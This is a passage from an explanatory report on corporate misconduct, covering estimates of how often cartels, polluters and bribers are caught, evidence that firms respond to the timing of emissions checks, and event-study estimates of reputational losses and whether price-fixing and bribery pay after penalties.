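The basic model assumes that all companies are equally likely to be caught, which is doubtful because a conglomerate can join cartels in several industries. It also assumes that captures are independent, although one raid can expose every member of a cartel. Ormosi checked how badly the data violate these assumptions, found the problem tolerable and widened his margins of error to allow for it. The method also requires that the Commission searched the whole EU equally hard, and that companies caught once could still be identified if they merged or changed names. Ormosi accounted for name changes when he collected the data.

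A bigger limitation is that the estimates describe only companies that the Commission caught at least once. Companies that it never caught are presumably harder to catch, so Ormosi regards his figures as upper limits. However, the model also has a bias that makes detection look rarer than it was. If a company left one cartel, competed honestly for five years and then joined another, the model counts those five years as years in which the company escaped detection. García-Verdugo and colleagues note that Park and colleagues (2018) criticized the model for ignoring such breaks. Using a different method, Park and colleagues estimated the yearly chance of punishment for American cartels at between 9% and 23%.

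Combe and colleagues' 13% is an upper limit on the annual detection rate, because it also includes collapses. Ormosi's estimates for known offenders are about as high. Both figures could hold for all European cartels only if those cartels almost never collapsed on their own. It seems more likely that companies with a record are easier to catch than others, in which case the annual detection rate for all cartels is well below 13%.

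### Air pollution on days without monitoring

Satellites can detect air pollution, whereas no instrument can detect a secret agreement on prices. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the concentration of fine particles in the air and penalises counties that exceed the limits. Monitors are expensive to run, so the agency lets many sites measure the air only one day in six. It publishes the schedule in advance, so anyone who wants cleaner readings knows when to cut pollution.

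Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used daily satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution around 1,193 of these sites on monitored and unmonitored days. Pollution was flat over the five unmonitored days and dropped sharply on the sixth, when monitors were running. On average it was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends.

Nothing in nature follows a six-day cycle that matches the EPA's calendar, so deliberate behaviour is the obvious explanation. Zou tested it in places where nobody had a reason to game the schedule. He found no gap around sites that monitor every day, or around more than 800 sites that mostly follow the six-day calendar but measure pollutants with no legal limit. Around 490 sites that shut down, the gap had been about 2.1%, and it closed once the monitors were gone because pollution rose on the days that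 used to be monitored. This suggests that people had been reducing pollution on those days rather than postponing it to the next.

The gap exceeded 7% when the previous month's pollution had been above the annual limit, and it disappeared when pollution was far below the limit. A county in danger of breaking the rules could therefore look cleaner in the official record than it was.

Local officials may share the blame with companies. They see last month's readings, which individual factories rarely do, and compliance is judged by county. Zou found that on days when the monitors were running, local governments were 10% more likely to issue warnings asking residents to drive less and save energy. Local industry mattered too, since counties with many makers of wood products, which often have spare capacity and can shift production, tended to have large gaps in pollution between monitored and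 unmonitored days.

Some officials may also switch the monitors off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, checked whether more than 1,300 American monitors tended to stop recording when local governments forecast bad air. They found clusters of monitors that did in 14 metropolitan areas.

These studies measure how far the official record is from reality, not how many polluters break the rules. A factory that runs at full capacity on an unmonitored day may be within its permit, so the 1.6% gap can't be converted into a detection rate. But it is strong evidence that people respond to the timing of checks, even when the checks are routine and the stakes for any one polluter are small. Checking more often seems to help. At sites that monitored one day in three, the average gap was under 0.3% and could have been due to chance.

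### How researchers caught Volkswagen

Volkswagen went further and installed software in its diesel models that recognised an official emissions test and turned on pollution controls that were inactive in normal driving. Carmakers had to test vehicles after sale and report the results, and the EPA tested a few dozen more each year in its own laboratory. Neither programme found a problem, according to *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015), a briefing for the US Congress.

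The people who found the problem had expected the cars to be clean. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, knew that diesel cars in Europe polluted more on the road than in tests. According to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), it wanted to show European lawmakers that low emissions were feasible, so it decided to test diesels sold in the United States, where the limits were stricter.

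In spring 2013, a team from West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to two Volkswagens and a BMW and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The BMW met its targets, so the technology to comply existed. Yet Fortune (2015) reported that similar cars passed the official test in the California regulator's laboratory.

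It still took more than two years to establish what had happened. The university team delivered its final report in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed a software problem and announced a voluntary recall that December. Its engineers did not admit to the Californian regulator until September 2015 that the cars contained a "defeat device", the legal term for equipment that disables emissions controls. By then the company had put the software in a reported 11 million cars worldwide. It later pleaded guilty to destroying documents related to the scheme, according to the Justice Department.

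Regulators must already have known about defeat devices. Yacobucci lists cases going back to 1973, when Volkswagen itself was among the accused. In 1998 the EPA accused seven makers of truck engines of using them, and also settled with Honda and Ford. Yet the EPA kept relying on tests that a car's software could recognise.

This single case can't show how many similar schemes have escaped detection, but it does show that the number of checks can be a poor guide to the chance of being caught. Each laboratory test had almost no chance of exposing the software, so a thousand more would have achieved little. A single road trip with three cars was enough because it measured them in a way the software was not designed to handle.

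### Companies' own records

Soltes's figure of two cases a week comes from a similar comparison, between what companies know about their own misconduct and what the authorities have on record. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Study Finds Major Corporations Engage in Wrongdoing Twice A Week*, Soltes had the confidential 2017 records of three multinationals with an average of about 96,000 employees. Their investigators had confirmed an average of 128 cases per company, including 18 of bribery and 16 of financial fraud. The rest included environmental violations and abuses of workers' rights.

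Soltes then looked up the same three companies in public records. None appeared that year in Justice Department or SEC enforcement records, or in lists of securities fraud lawsuits. Violation Tracker, the broadest public database of penalties, listed an average of two violations per company, 1/64 of the internal figure.

The three companies are a tiny sample, and they had volunteered their records for a benchmarking exercise. Soltes therefore checked the result against figures from NAVEX, which runs hotlines for employees at 5,779 organisations. These organisations receive 1.4 reports per 100 employees each year, or 1,344 for a company with 96,000 staff. About 18.5% of the reports, or 249, concern corporate misconduct, and investigators confirm half of those. That gives about 124 cases, close to the earlier figure of 128. The match is partly luck, because NAVEX's figures leave out cases that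 reach investigators by other routes, but it suggests that the three companies were not unusual.

The share of corporate misconduct that the authorities catch cannot be estimated by dividing 2 by 128, which gives 1.6%. The two violations in the database need not be among the 128 in the files. The files also mix serious offences that regulators would have wanted to know about with minor ones that they reasonably ignore, and many of the cases would probably never have led to a penalty even if a regulator had known about them. Finally, the files contain only cases that the company itself caught, sometimes at its own expense, so they may leave out some of the worst, such as schemes that senior managers approved of.

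The safer conclusion is that a clean public record is weak evidence that a company has obeyed the law. In a given year, a listed company has about a 0.5% chance of a criminal sanction from the Justice Department and a 1.1% chance of an SEC enforcement action over its accounts. A researcher relying on such records would have wrongly classed all three of Soltes's companies as non-offenders.

### Why there is no single detection rate

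Most of these methods compare two observations of the same conduct, and they work best when violators have not prepared for one of them. Zou used satellite images from days when the monitors were off, and the West Virginia team took road measurements of cars that had passed laboratory tests. The Andersen estimate, that about a third of accounting frauds are detected, depends on a second audit that nobody expected. Estimates from cartel lifespans have no second observation, so they can only give an upper bound on the detection rate.

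The results are hard to combine because they measure different things. Cartel researchers estimate the chance of being caught in a given year, Soltes compares numbers of cases, and Zou measures a gap in air quality. Even where the units match, the chance of being caught depends on who can notice the violation. A manufacturer that buys steel every month may suspect collusion when all its suppliers raise prices together, but shoppers who each overpay by a few cents probably won't. Both sides of a bribe want to keep it secret, and the bribery estimate of 6.4% covers only cases that led to enforcement. Nitrogen oxides from a car are easy to measure, but only for someone who has the instruments and thinks to use them on the road.

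Detection rates also change over time. Ormosi's estimates for European cartels peaked around 1993 and 1998, around the time America reformed its leniency programme and Europe introduced one. Violators also learn how the authorities look for them, which makes old rates a poor guide to current ones.

*Corporate Crime and Punishment*, an article in the Texas Law Review, notes that the US government does not measure corporate crime rates as it does the rates of most other crimes. The article instead uses indirect measures such as consumer complaints and whistleblower reports, all of which rose over the decade it covers. A rise could mean more misconduct or a greater willingness to report it. The nearest thing to a full count of cartels comes from countries such as Finland and Norway, which once allowed cartels and required them to register.

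For a kind of misconduct that nobody has studied, the best available base rate is the detection rate for misconduct that leaves similar evidence that similar people can see. Most published detection rates for cartels are upper limits, so an estimate based on them is more likely to be too high than too low.

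## What does being caught cost a company?

American companies caught misstating their accounts lose far more from damage to their reputation than from fines and settlements, while companies caught polluting lose only about as much as they pay in legal penalties. The most likely explanation is that people stop doing business with a company that cheated them, or demand better terms, whereas a factory's neighbours usually don't do business with it anyway.

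Courts and regulators publish legal penalties, but nobody publishes a company's reputational loss, so researchers infer it from share prices.

### Event studies

A share's price depends on what investors expect the company to earn in future. If news of a fraud makes them expect a fine in three years' time and fewer customers for the next ten, the price should fall at once by the present value of both. An event study measures this fall. The simplest version takes the share's return on the day of the news and subtracts the market's return on the same day:

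**abnormal return = company's return − market's return**

If a share falls 12% on a day when the whole market falls 2%, its abnormal return is −10%. Some researchers first estimate how strongly the share usually moves with the market, so they don't mistake a volatile share's ordinary swings for a reaction to the news.

The method works best when the news is a surprise and arrives all at once, which is rare for accounting fraud. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) covers all 585 enforcement actions for financial misrepresentation that the SEC and the Justice Department began between 1978 and 2002. A typical case starts with a trigger, such as a company admitting to irregularities or an auditor resigning. An investigation, charges, shareholder lawsuits and a settlement follow, and the average case takes more than four years.

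Shares fell most on the day of the trigger, by an average of 25% after adjusting for market movements. Platinum Software's fell 64% when it announced that four top officers were leaving and that it would have to correct its published results. Shares fell by an average of 14% on news of an investigation, and by about 7% on each announcement by the authorities. Karpoff and colleagues added up the abnormal returns on all these dates for the 384 companies with enough data, and found that the companies lost an average of 38% of their value.

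### Splitting the loss into three parts

Part of that 38% is the reversal of an earlier overvaluation rather than a penalty. Suppose a company has $100 million of assets on its books, and investors value it at 1.5 times that, or $150 million. Its managers then overstate the assets by $10 million, which raises its market value to $165 million. When the truth comes out, the company loses that extra $15 million of market value, even if nobody sues and every customer stays.

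To estimate this correction, Karpoff and colleagues took the largest amount that each company wrote off its assets in any one year after the fraud. They multiplied it by the typical ratio of market value to book value in the company's industry. For the legal penalties, they used the fines and class-action settlements that the company eventually faced, on the assumption that investors had guessed these correctly on average. They read whatever remained as the reputational loss:

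**reputational loss = total fall − price correction − legal penalties**

| Part of the loss | Total for 384 companies | Share | Per dollar of inflated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price correction | $37.4 billion | 25% | $1.00 |
| Legal penalties | $13.6 billion | 9% | $0.36 |
| Reputational loss | $101.5 billion | 67% | $2.71 |

The reputational loss was about 7.5 times the legal penalties. For every dollar of inflated value that a fraud had created, the company lost that dollar and about three more.

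Legal penalties were low partly because many companies paid none. Regulators fined only 47 of the 585 companies, and half of those fines were below $0.9 million. Shareholder lawsuits were more common, with 231 cases, and brought in more money.

A few very large companies dominate the dollar totals in the table. The average company lost $397 million, but the median company lost $21 million. Three companies (WorldCom, Cendant and AOL Time Warner) account for more than half of the penalties, and the authorities later cut WorldCom's $2.28 billion fine to $750 million. The exact ratio of 7.5 therefore depends heavily on a handful of cases. The broader finding that companies lose more than they pay in fines and settlements still holds, because the median company paid neither and lost about 30% of its value.

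### How much of the remainder is really reputation?

The reputational loss is calculated by subtracting the other two parts from the total loss, so any error in those parts changes it. The price correction is the most likely source of a large error. Karpoff and colleagues value the false assets at an ordinary multiple for the industry, but a fraud can also make a company appear to be growing quickly, and investors pay a higher multiple for growth.

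Suppose the false figures in the earlier example had also persuaded investors to value the company at twice its assets instead of 1.5 times. Its market value would have been $220 million, and it would have fallen by $70 million when the truth came out, even without any loss of reputation. Under the method, $15 million would count as a price correction and the other $55 million as reputational loss.

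Karpoff and colleagues checked how much such an error could matter. When they raised the multiple by half, the reputational loss was still more than five times the legal penalties. If the true price correction were twice their estimate, the figures in the table imply that the reputational loss would be nearly five times the penalties. The correction would have to be 3.7 times their estimate to eliminate the reputational loss. An error that large is possible for a company whose whole appeal was its growth, but unlikely for the average company in the sample.

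"Reputation" is also a loose label for the remainder, which includes the time managers spend on the investigation and the cost of new financial controls. A company would face both even if everyone still trusted it. The remainder includes unreported legal bills too, but Karpoff and colleagues calculate that even if these equalled all the fines and settlements, more than half of the total fall would remain unexplained.

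Other errors make the estimate too low. News often leaks before an official announcement, and the price then falls on days the study does not count. Of the 384 companies, 190 failed or left the stock exchange before their case ended, leaving no share price to measure after that. Some of the write-offs had nothing to do with fraud, which makes the estimated price correction too large and the reputational loss too small. Karpoff and colleagues conclude that they have probably understated the reputational loss. That is less certain than they suggest, because the growth problem makes the estimate too high.

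Among the 194 companies that survived, the reputational loss was an even larger share of the total, at 73%, which suggests that the finding isn't just the result of fraud hiding companies that were already failing. Karpoff and colleagues also cite some evidence from other kinds of misconduct. Murphy, Shrieves and Tibbs found that companies with larger reputational losses went on to earn less and pay more for capital.

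The cases the authorities pursued were probably worse than average, so a company considering a smaller fraud could reasonably expect to lose less than 38% if caught.

### Smaller losses in the wider literature

Most studies of financial misconduct find much smaller falls in share price. *Financial Crime and Punishment* (de Batz and Kočenda, 2023), a meta-analysis, combined 480 estimates from 111 event studies. The studies cover about 32,500 disclosures of misconduct in 17 countries, including insider trading and late announcements as well as false accounts. Share prices fell by an average of 4.8% over a few days.

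Even this average is probably too high, because researchers and journals tend to prefer striking results. A study with few cases gives an imprecise estimate, which could by chance be far too high or far too low. If only the dramatic ones reach publication, the imprecise studies will show larger falls than the precise ones. De Batz and Kočenda test for this by fitting the equation

**reported return = true return + bias × standard error**

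The standard error measures how imprecise an estimate is. It would be zero for a perfectly precise study, so the equation's value at zero is its estimate of the true return. The imprecise studies reported much larger falls. After correcting for this, de Batz and Kočenda estimate the average fall at 1.3%, or 2.1% when they first adjust for the number of days each study covered. They conclude that the published literature exaggerates the fall more than threefold.

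The exaggeration may be smaller than that. When de Batz and Kočenda gave priority to estimates from better journals and more careful methods, the corrected fall was between 0.5% and 1.4% a day, depending on how they defined quality. The uncorrected figure was 1.8% a day. If the true fall is 1.4%, the uncorrected figure is too high by less than a third.

Dividing Karpoff and colleagues' 38% by three would be a mistake, because most of the studies in the meta-analysis measure a single announcement over about four days, whereas the 38% adds up announcements over several years. Accounting frauds also bring larger falls (0.95% a day after correction) than other offences (0.35%), and falls are larger in the United States than elsewhere. The meta-analysis also measures the total fall in price, not just the part due to reputation. It suggests that 38% is typical only of serious American accounting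 cases, and that most companies caught in a financial offence lose a few per cent of their value.

De Batz and Kočenda stopped collecting studies in May 2020, but later work is broadly consistent with theirs. *Governance-Related Reputation Shocks and Market Reactions* (2026), a conference paper, finds that American companies' share prices fell after governance incidents between 2007 and 2023.

### A cleaner test in Britain

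British regulators used to keep an investigation secret until they had finished it, then announce the offence and the penalty together. British shareholders almost never sued. Investors therefore learned nearly everything from a single announcement, so the British data avoid much of the guesswork that the American data require.

In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) used this to test whether it matters who suffers from the misconduct. They began with 341 announcements from 2001 to early 2011, of which 83 concerned listed companies. They dropped cases where the news had leaked, where the regulator had not yet set the compensation, or where other news about the company came out at the same time. That left 40 cases, 29 of them involving financial companies.

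In 26 cases the misconduct harmed customers or investors. Several insurers, for example, had sold people unsuitable policies for paying off their mortgages, and some companies had been slow to tell investors about bad news. Share prices fell by an average of 2.6% over three days. Fines and compensation came to 0.3% of the companies' value, so the remaining 2.3% was reputational loss.

In the other 14 cases the misconduct harmed outsiders. Royal Bank of Scotland, for instance, had failed to follow rules against money laundering. These companies' share prices rose by 0.2%, which is indistinguishable from no change. Yet the fines in these cases were slightly larger as a share of company value than in the first 26.

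Armour and colleagues are often cited as finding that reputational losses are nine times the fine. That figure compares the average loss in all 40 cases with the fines alone. In the 26 cases that harmed customers or investors, the loss was about 18 times the fine, or 7.5 times the fine and compensation together. The 7.5 figure matches the American ratio, but this is probably a coincidence, since the American companies lost a far larger share of their value.

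Armour and colleagues found no sign that share prices also fell because companies had to give up profitable practices. Share prices fell no further when the misconduct had clearly made money, as mis-selling does, than when it hadn't, as with careless handling of customers' data.

But their sample is small, and half of the 14 cases that harmed outsiders were failures to report share transactions properly. Investors might have ignored such a technical offence whoever it harmed. The result also weakens when Armour and colleagues put back most of the cases they had dropped. In this larger sample of 80 cases, the average fall for misconduct against customers or investors is 1.3%, and one of their two statistical tests can't rule out chance. The fall for misconduct against outsiders is still roughly zero.

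### Harm to people who don't deal with the company

A company suffers a reputational loss only if someone who deals with it changes their behaviour. Investors who learn that a company's accounts were false have reason to doubt the next set. Bank customers who bought a bad product can take their money elsewhere. People whose water a chemical plant has contaminated may be angrier than either group, but they probably never bought chemicals from the company. The manufacturers that buy from it still get the same product at the same price.

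Pollution is the best-studied example. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) compared companies' losses in market value with the fines, damages and clean-up costs they faced. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the sample covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and the fines were known for 148 of them. Share prices fell by about 1% in the two days around the first press report. This loss was similar to the legal penalties, and companies with larger penalties lost more. Investors seem to have reacted almost entirely to the expected legal costs.

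Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) repeated the analysis in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* and confirmed the result. In more recent data, they found smaller falls in share prices and again no significant reputational loss on average, even though public concern about the environment might have been expected to make investors and customers less forgiving.

| Misconduct | Who suffers | Fall in share price | Reputational loss |
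|---|---|---|---|
| False accounts, US | Investors | 38% over the whole case | About 7.5 times the legal penalties |
| Financial offences, UK | Customers or investors | 2.6% over three days | 2.3% of company value |
| Financial offences, UK | Outsiders | None detected | None detected |
| Environmental violations, US | Mostly outsiders | About 1% over two days | None detected |

Bribery fits the same pattern. Karpoff and colleagues found almost no reputational loss among companies that paid foreign bribes but were not also charged with fraud. *Are Firms Penalized for Their Involvement in Human Rights Violations* (2025) found that accusations of human rights violations had no effect on share prices. The study also tested whether differences between cases were explained by media coverage, how clearly the company was to blame, or campaigns by non-governmental organisations.

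In Becker's formula, the total penalty for harming outsiders is therefore close to the legal penalty alone. In a VoxEU column, Armour and colleagues conclude that regulators should penalize such misconduct much more heavily than misconduct against customers or investors.

Where studies detected no reputational loss, they rule out large average losses of the kind that follow accounting fraud, but not small ones. Share prices move for many reasons, and a loss of a few tenths of a per cent would be hard to find in samples of this size. For a company worth $100 billion, a 0.3% loss is $300 million, which is more than many fines.

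### Evidence against a sharp divide

At least one study finds that investors do react when companies harm outsiders. The economist Philipp Krüger examined 2,116 events that showed companies behaving well or badly towards society. According to Mirova's *Corporate Goodness and Shareholder Wealth*, a summary of his paper, share prices fell significantly after bad news, especially when it concerned harm to communities or the environment.

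Krüger's result conflicts less with the pollution studies than it seems to, because it measures the total fall in share price, including the fines and lawsuits that investors expect. The pollution studies also found that prices fell, and attributed the fall to legal costs. Still, a strong reaction to community harm is hard to reconcile with the finding that human rights accusations have no effect. The studies may differ in which events they count as serious.

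Customers can also punish a company for harm they didn't suffer. The economists Lint Barrage, Eric Chyn and Justine Hastings found that BP's American petrol stations sold less fuel, at lower margins, in the month after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. BP's earlier advertising about its environmental record reduced the effect on margins. Drivers can easily boycott a petrol brand because there is usually another station nearby. Buyers of industrial chemicals have fewer alternatives and feel less public pressure.

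Harm to outsiders can also reveal something that matters to customers. Volkswagen's diesel fumes mostly harmed people who had never bought its cars, but the company had also deceived its buyers, who thought they were paying for a clean engine. The theory therefore predicts a reputational loss, and the company's shares did fall sharply.

Harming customers evidently doesn't guarantee a large loss. General Motors knew about a faulty ignition switch for more than a decade before fixing it, and the fault killed over 100 people, many of them the company's own customers. Yet investors initially reacted much less severely than they did to Volkswagen's scandal. They may have expected buyers to forgive a defect more readily than a deliberate deception, or expected the legal costs to be manageable.

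### Recovery and damage to competitors

An event study measures what investors expect soon after the news, so the measured loss already accounts for any recovery they foresee. If they think customers will return after two years, the share price will fall by only two years' worth of lost business. A company that regains its customers may therefore still have lost as much as the study measured. In the British cases, the fall in price had not reversed ten trading days later, but that is too soon to tell whether investors had overreacted.

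In Karpoff and colleagues' accounting study, 34% of the companies filed for bankruptcy during the period studied. The evidence on whether surviving companies recover is mixed. David Farber, an accounting researcher, reported in 2005 that within three years of being caught in fraud, companies had about as many outside directors as similar companies. Those that improved their governance also had better share-price performance. But financial analysts and large investors had not returned in greater numbers, which suggests that some distrust remained.

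Other companies can also bear part of the cost. Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues estimated that the Volkswagen scandal reduced American sales of BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart, mainly because it damaged the reputation of German carmakers as a group. A company deciding whether to cheat does not take such losses into account, but they give its competitors a reason either to want it caught early or to keep quiet about what they know.

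## Which kinds of misconduct have paid after penalties?

Price-fixing has most clearly paid. The typical cartel in the main American study kept much of its gain after fines and lawsuits. Foreign bribery has also paid on average, mainly because the authorities caught few of the companies involved. DuPont paid far more for its pollution than it had saved, though it may still have been reasonable to expect a profit when the company chose to pollute in 1984. American employers who underpay their staff lose money if inspectors catch them, but inspections are so rare that many employers can still expect to profit.

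### What companies gain from bribes

Karpoff and colleagues studied all 143 enforcement actions for foreign bribery that American authorities brought against listed companies between 1978 and May 2013. The schemes lasted about five years on average. The median company paid $1.05 million in bribes, while Siemens, the German engineering group, paid $1.79 billion.

The authorities estimate how much a company gained from its bribes in order to set the fine. Karpoff and colleagues converted these estimates from book value to market value and used them to value the projects. For the penalties, they added up fines, settlements, legal bills and the cost of any outside monitor. Only 48 companies disclosed their legal bills, so they estimated the rest with a statistical model. As in their accounting study, the reputational loss is the remainder.

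Three companies lacked share-price data. For the other 140, the averages were as follows:

| Average, as % of market value | All 140 companies | 127 without fraud charges | 13 with fraud charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the project | 3.25 | 3.15 | 4.25 |
| Bribe | 0.58 | 0.36 | 2.75 |
| Fines, legal bills and monitoring | 3.27 | 2.66 | 9.31 |
| Correction of false accounts | 0.78 | 0.52 | 3.30 |
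| Reputational loss | 1.01 | −0.81 | 18.79 |
| Realised value | −2.39 | +0.42 | −29.89 |

The last three costs add up to 5.06% of market value for the whole sample. With a 6.4% chance of being caught, that gives

**expected value = 3.25 − 0.58 − (0.064 × 5.06) = 2.35% of market value**

Bribery would break even if the chance of being caught were (3.25 − 0.58) ÷ 5.06, or 52.8%. If that chance stayed at 6.4%, the total penalty would have to be 8.3 times as large to make bribery unprofitable on average. The authorities control only part of that penalty, so they would have to raise fines and monitoring costs about 22-fold.

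Of the 140 companies that the authorities caught bribing, 13 also faced charges of financial fraud, which had little to do with the bribery but came out at the same time. Those 13 lost almost 30% of their market value overall, mostly through damage to their reputations. The other 127 still finished 0.42% ahead on average.

That last result is weaker than it looks because it includes a reputational gain of 0.81%. Karpoff and colleagues report that this gain is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and it's hard to see why being exposed for bribery would improve a company's standing. Without it, the 0.42% profit becomes a 0.39% loss. The safer conclusion is that companies caught only for bribery roughly broke even on average.

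Results also varied widely around the averages. By the authorities' estimates, the median project was worth 0.08% of the company's market value, while the median company paid 1.21% in fines, legal bills and monitoring. Most of the companies caught therefore probably lost money, and a few very valuable projects pulled the average up.

There is some evidence that the authorities undervalue the projects. Among the 62 companies for which Karpoff and colleagues could measure it, the median rise in share price when the company announced the contract was 2.23%. But contracts important enough to make the news were probably worth more than most.

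In *What determines the return to bribery?*, Cheung, Rau and Stouraitis used share prices to value 195 bribery cases from around the world. In one, the British defence company BAE Systems reportedly paid $179 million to an adviser to South Africa's defence minister and won a $2.5 billion contract for fighter aircraft. News of the contract added about $1.5 billion to BAE's market value, or $8.30 for every dollar of the bribe. The average gain was $122 million after subtracting the bribe, but outliers account for most of it. The median gain was close to zero, even before any penalty.

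Companies that escape detection might do better than those that were caught. Cheung and colleagues think the difference is small, because most of their cases came to light for reasons that had little to do with the company's own conduct. Investigators had gone after the official who took the bribe, often following a change of government.

Both studies overstate the gain from bribery in one respect, because they count the project's whole value even though the company might have won the contract honestly. If it had an even chance of winning without a bribe, the bribe gained it only half that value. On Karpoff and colleagues' averages, the chance of being caught at which bribery breaks even would then fall from 52.8% to about 21%. At a 6.4% chance of being caught, bribery would stop paying only if companies had about a 72% chance of winning honestly, and companies with odds that good have little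 reason to bribe.

### Where the 6.4% comes from

Nobody knows how many companies pay bribes, so Karpoff and colleagues built a statistical profile of the ones authorities had caught. They had data on 6,857 companies with foreign sales between 1975 and 2010, including 108 known bribers. The known bribers tended to be large, with heavy debts and big research budgets, and they often worked in corrupt industries and countries. Karpoff and colleagues used the profile to score every company for each year, and counted a company as a briber if its score stayed above a threshold for five years in a row, the typical length of a scheme.

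The result depends on the threshold. One low enough to include all 108 known bribers would also include about 90% of the other companies. A higher threshold wrongly accuses fewer companies but misses more of the known bribers. Karpoff and colleagues gave the two kinds of error equal weight and chose the threshold that best balanced them. It picked out 100 of the 108 known bribers and 1,467 of the other 6,749 companies, which makes 1,567 in all:

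**share of companies that bribed = 1,567 ÷ 6,857 = 22.9%**

**chance of being caught = 100 ÷ 1,567 = 6.4%**

The 6.4% is therefore the share of suspected bribers that the authorities *ever* caught, and Karpoff and colleagues wrongly treat it as a yearly chance in their shorter summary. Over a five-year scheme, 6.4% works out at about 1.3% a year.

The calculation treats all 1,467 of the uncaught companies as guilty. They resemble the known bribers, but the authorities may just prefer to pursue large multinationals, in which case the profile describes what attracts prosecutors. Karpoff and colleagues tested the profile on 45 companies that faced bribery cases between 2013 and 2016, and it identified 43 of them. The test can't rule out this explanation, because a profile of the companies prosecutors prefer to pursue would also have passed it.

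Other reasonable thresholds put the chance of being caught between about 4% and 7.5%. The conclusion that bribery paid on average would hold even if the estimate were off by much more than that. The chance would reach 52.8% only if about 190 of the 1,567 suspected companies had paid bribes and the rest, nearly nine in ten, were innocent.

A bigger problem is that enforcement changed over the period. Until 2006, the authorities brought a median of one case a year, but in 2010 they brought 22. A company that started bribing in 2008 faced a higher risk than the long-run average.

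Enforcement has since weakened. In February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to pause new cases under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. The department resumed enforcement that June, under guidelines that give priority to cases involving organised crime, national security or harm to identifiable American competitors.

By Karpoff and colleagues' figures, even abolishing the law would change the incentive to bribe only slightly. The expected penalty was 0.32% of market value (6.4% of 5.06%), so removing it would raise the expected value of a bribe-won project from 2.35% to 2.67%. The pause probably removed only part of that penalty, because prosecutors usually have five years to bring charges and a later administration could still pursue bribes paid in 2025.

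### Cartels that profit even when caught

Most American cartel cases settle for much less than the triple damages that ought to make getting caught ruinous. Connor and Lande report that in 71 American cartel cases, the median settlement recovered 37% of the victims' losses and the average settlement 65%. Courts also don't add interest for the years victims wait for their money.

Cartels also face criminal fines, but the guidelines for setting them are based on a presumed price increase of 10%. The median increase is 23% across the 1,705 estimates in Connor and Lande's database, some of which are for cartels dating back to the 1700s.

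To test whether the combined sanctions are high enough, Connor and Lande gathered data on 75 cartels. For each, they added up the fines and private settlements, plus $6 million for every year that an executive spent in prison or under house arrest. They compared this total with the penalty that would make price-fixing unprofitable on average:

**deterrent penalty = overcharge ÷ chance of being caught and convicted**

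The overcharge is the extra money customers paid because of the cartel. Connor and Lande assumed a 25% to 30% chance of being caught and convicted. Actual sanctions came to 9% to 12% of the deterrent penalty using medians, and 16% to 21% using means. Only one of the 75 cartels clearly paid more than the deterrent penalty, and one other paid roughly that amount.

A cartel can pay far less than the deterrent penalty and still lose money. Suppose it overcharges customers by $100 million and has a 25% chance of being caught, so the deterrent penalty is $400 million. If it is caught and pays $200 million, half the deterrent penalty, it is $100 million worse off than if it had competed honestly. If it pays $60 million, or 15%, it keeps $40 million.

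If cartels have a 25% chance of being caught, the deterrent penalty is four times the overcharge, so a caught cartel still profits if it pays less than 25% of that penalty. Most of the cartels in Connor and Lande's study did. Multiplying their percentages by four gives median sanctions of 36% to 40% of the overcharge and mean sanctions of 64% to 70%, so half of the cartels gave up at most 40% of the overcharge. Connor and Lande conclude that the great majority of companies in illegal cartels make a profit even after paying all the penalties.

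This is stronger evidence than the bribery results because it doesn't depend on the very uncertain detection rate. The figures also count prison time as a penalty, although it falls far more on executives than on the company. Connor's work for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, supports the same conclusion outside the United States. The median global cartel gave up 44% of its profits in penalties, and other cartels gave up less than half that share.

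The overcharge only approximates the cartel's profit, because a cartel that raises its prices loses some sales. The 75 cases are also old, and make up about half of the international cartels with complete data that American courts convicted between 1990 and 2005.

### The dispute over European fines

Economists disagree about whether fines on European cartels are high enough to deter them. Combe and Monnier (2011) found that only one of 64 fines was large enough. In *Are Cartel Fines Optimal?* (2013), Allain, Boyer and colleagues examined 121 fines that the European Commission imposed between 2005 and 2010, and concluded that roughly 30% to 80% were large enough, depending on the assumptions.

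The main reason for the gap is how each team calculated the deterrent fine. Take a cartel that earns €10 million a year for seven years and has a 15% chance of being caught each year:

| Method | Calculation | Deterrent fine |
|---|---|---|
| Combe and Monnier | Seven years' gain ÷ one year's chance (70 ÷ 0.15) | €467 million |
| Consistent seven-year version | Seven years' gain ÷ seven years' chance (70 ÷ 0.68) | €103 million |
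| Allain and colleagues | One year's gain ÷ one year's chance (10 ÷ 0.15) | €67 million |

Combe and Monnier's method compares seven years of profit with the chance of being caught in a single year, which makes the required fine much too high. The middle row corrects this by using the chance of being caught at some point in the seven years.

Allain and colleagues argue that a cartel's members decide every year whether to carry on, rather than committing themselves for seven years. Each extra year brings €10 million and a 15% chance of paying the fine, so continuing loses money on average if the fine is above €67 million. At least one member will then start undercutting the others or stop attending meetings, and the cartel will collapse.

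A fine can therefore deter cartels in general and still leave some caught cartels in profit. The seven-year cartel in the example earned €70 million, so it would keep €3 million after a €67 million fine. But its members could not have known at the start that it would last seven years. Another cartel might be caught in its first year and pay €67 million after earning only €10 million.

Allain and colleagues' method seems more sensible, but their results depend heavily on the 15% detection rate, which is probably too high. If the true rate were 5%, the deterrent fine in the example would be €200 million. In one of their scenarios, lowering the rate from 20% to 10% cuts the share of fines that deter from 60% to 33%. They also mostly used the fines before the Commission reduced them for companies that had confessed or cooperated, and many companies therefore paid less than the amounts used in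 the study.

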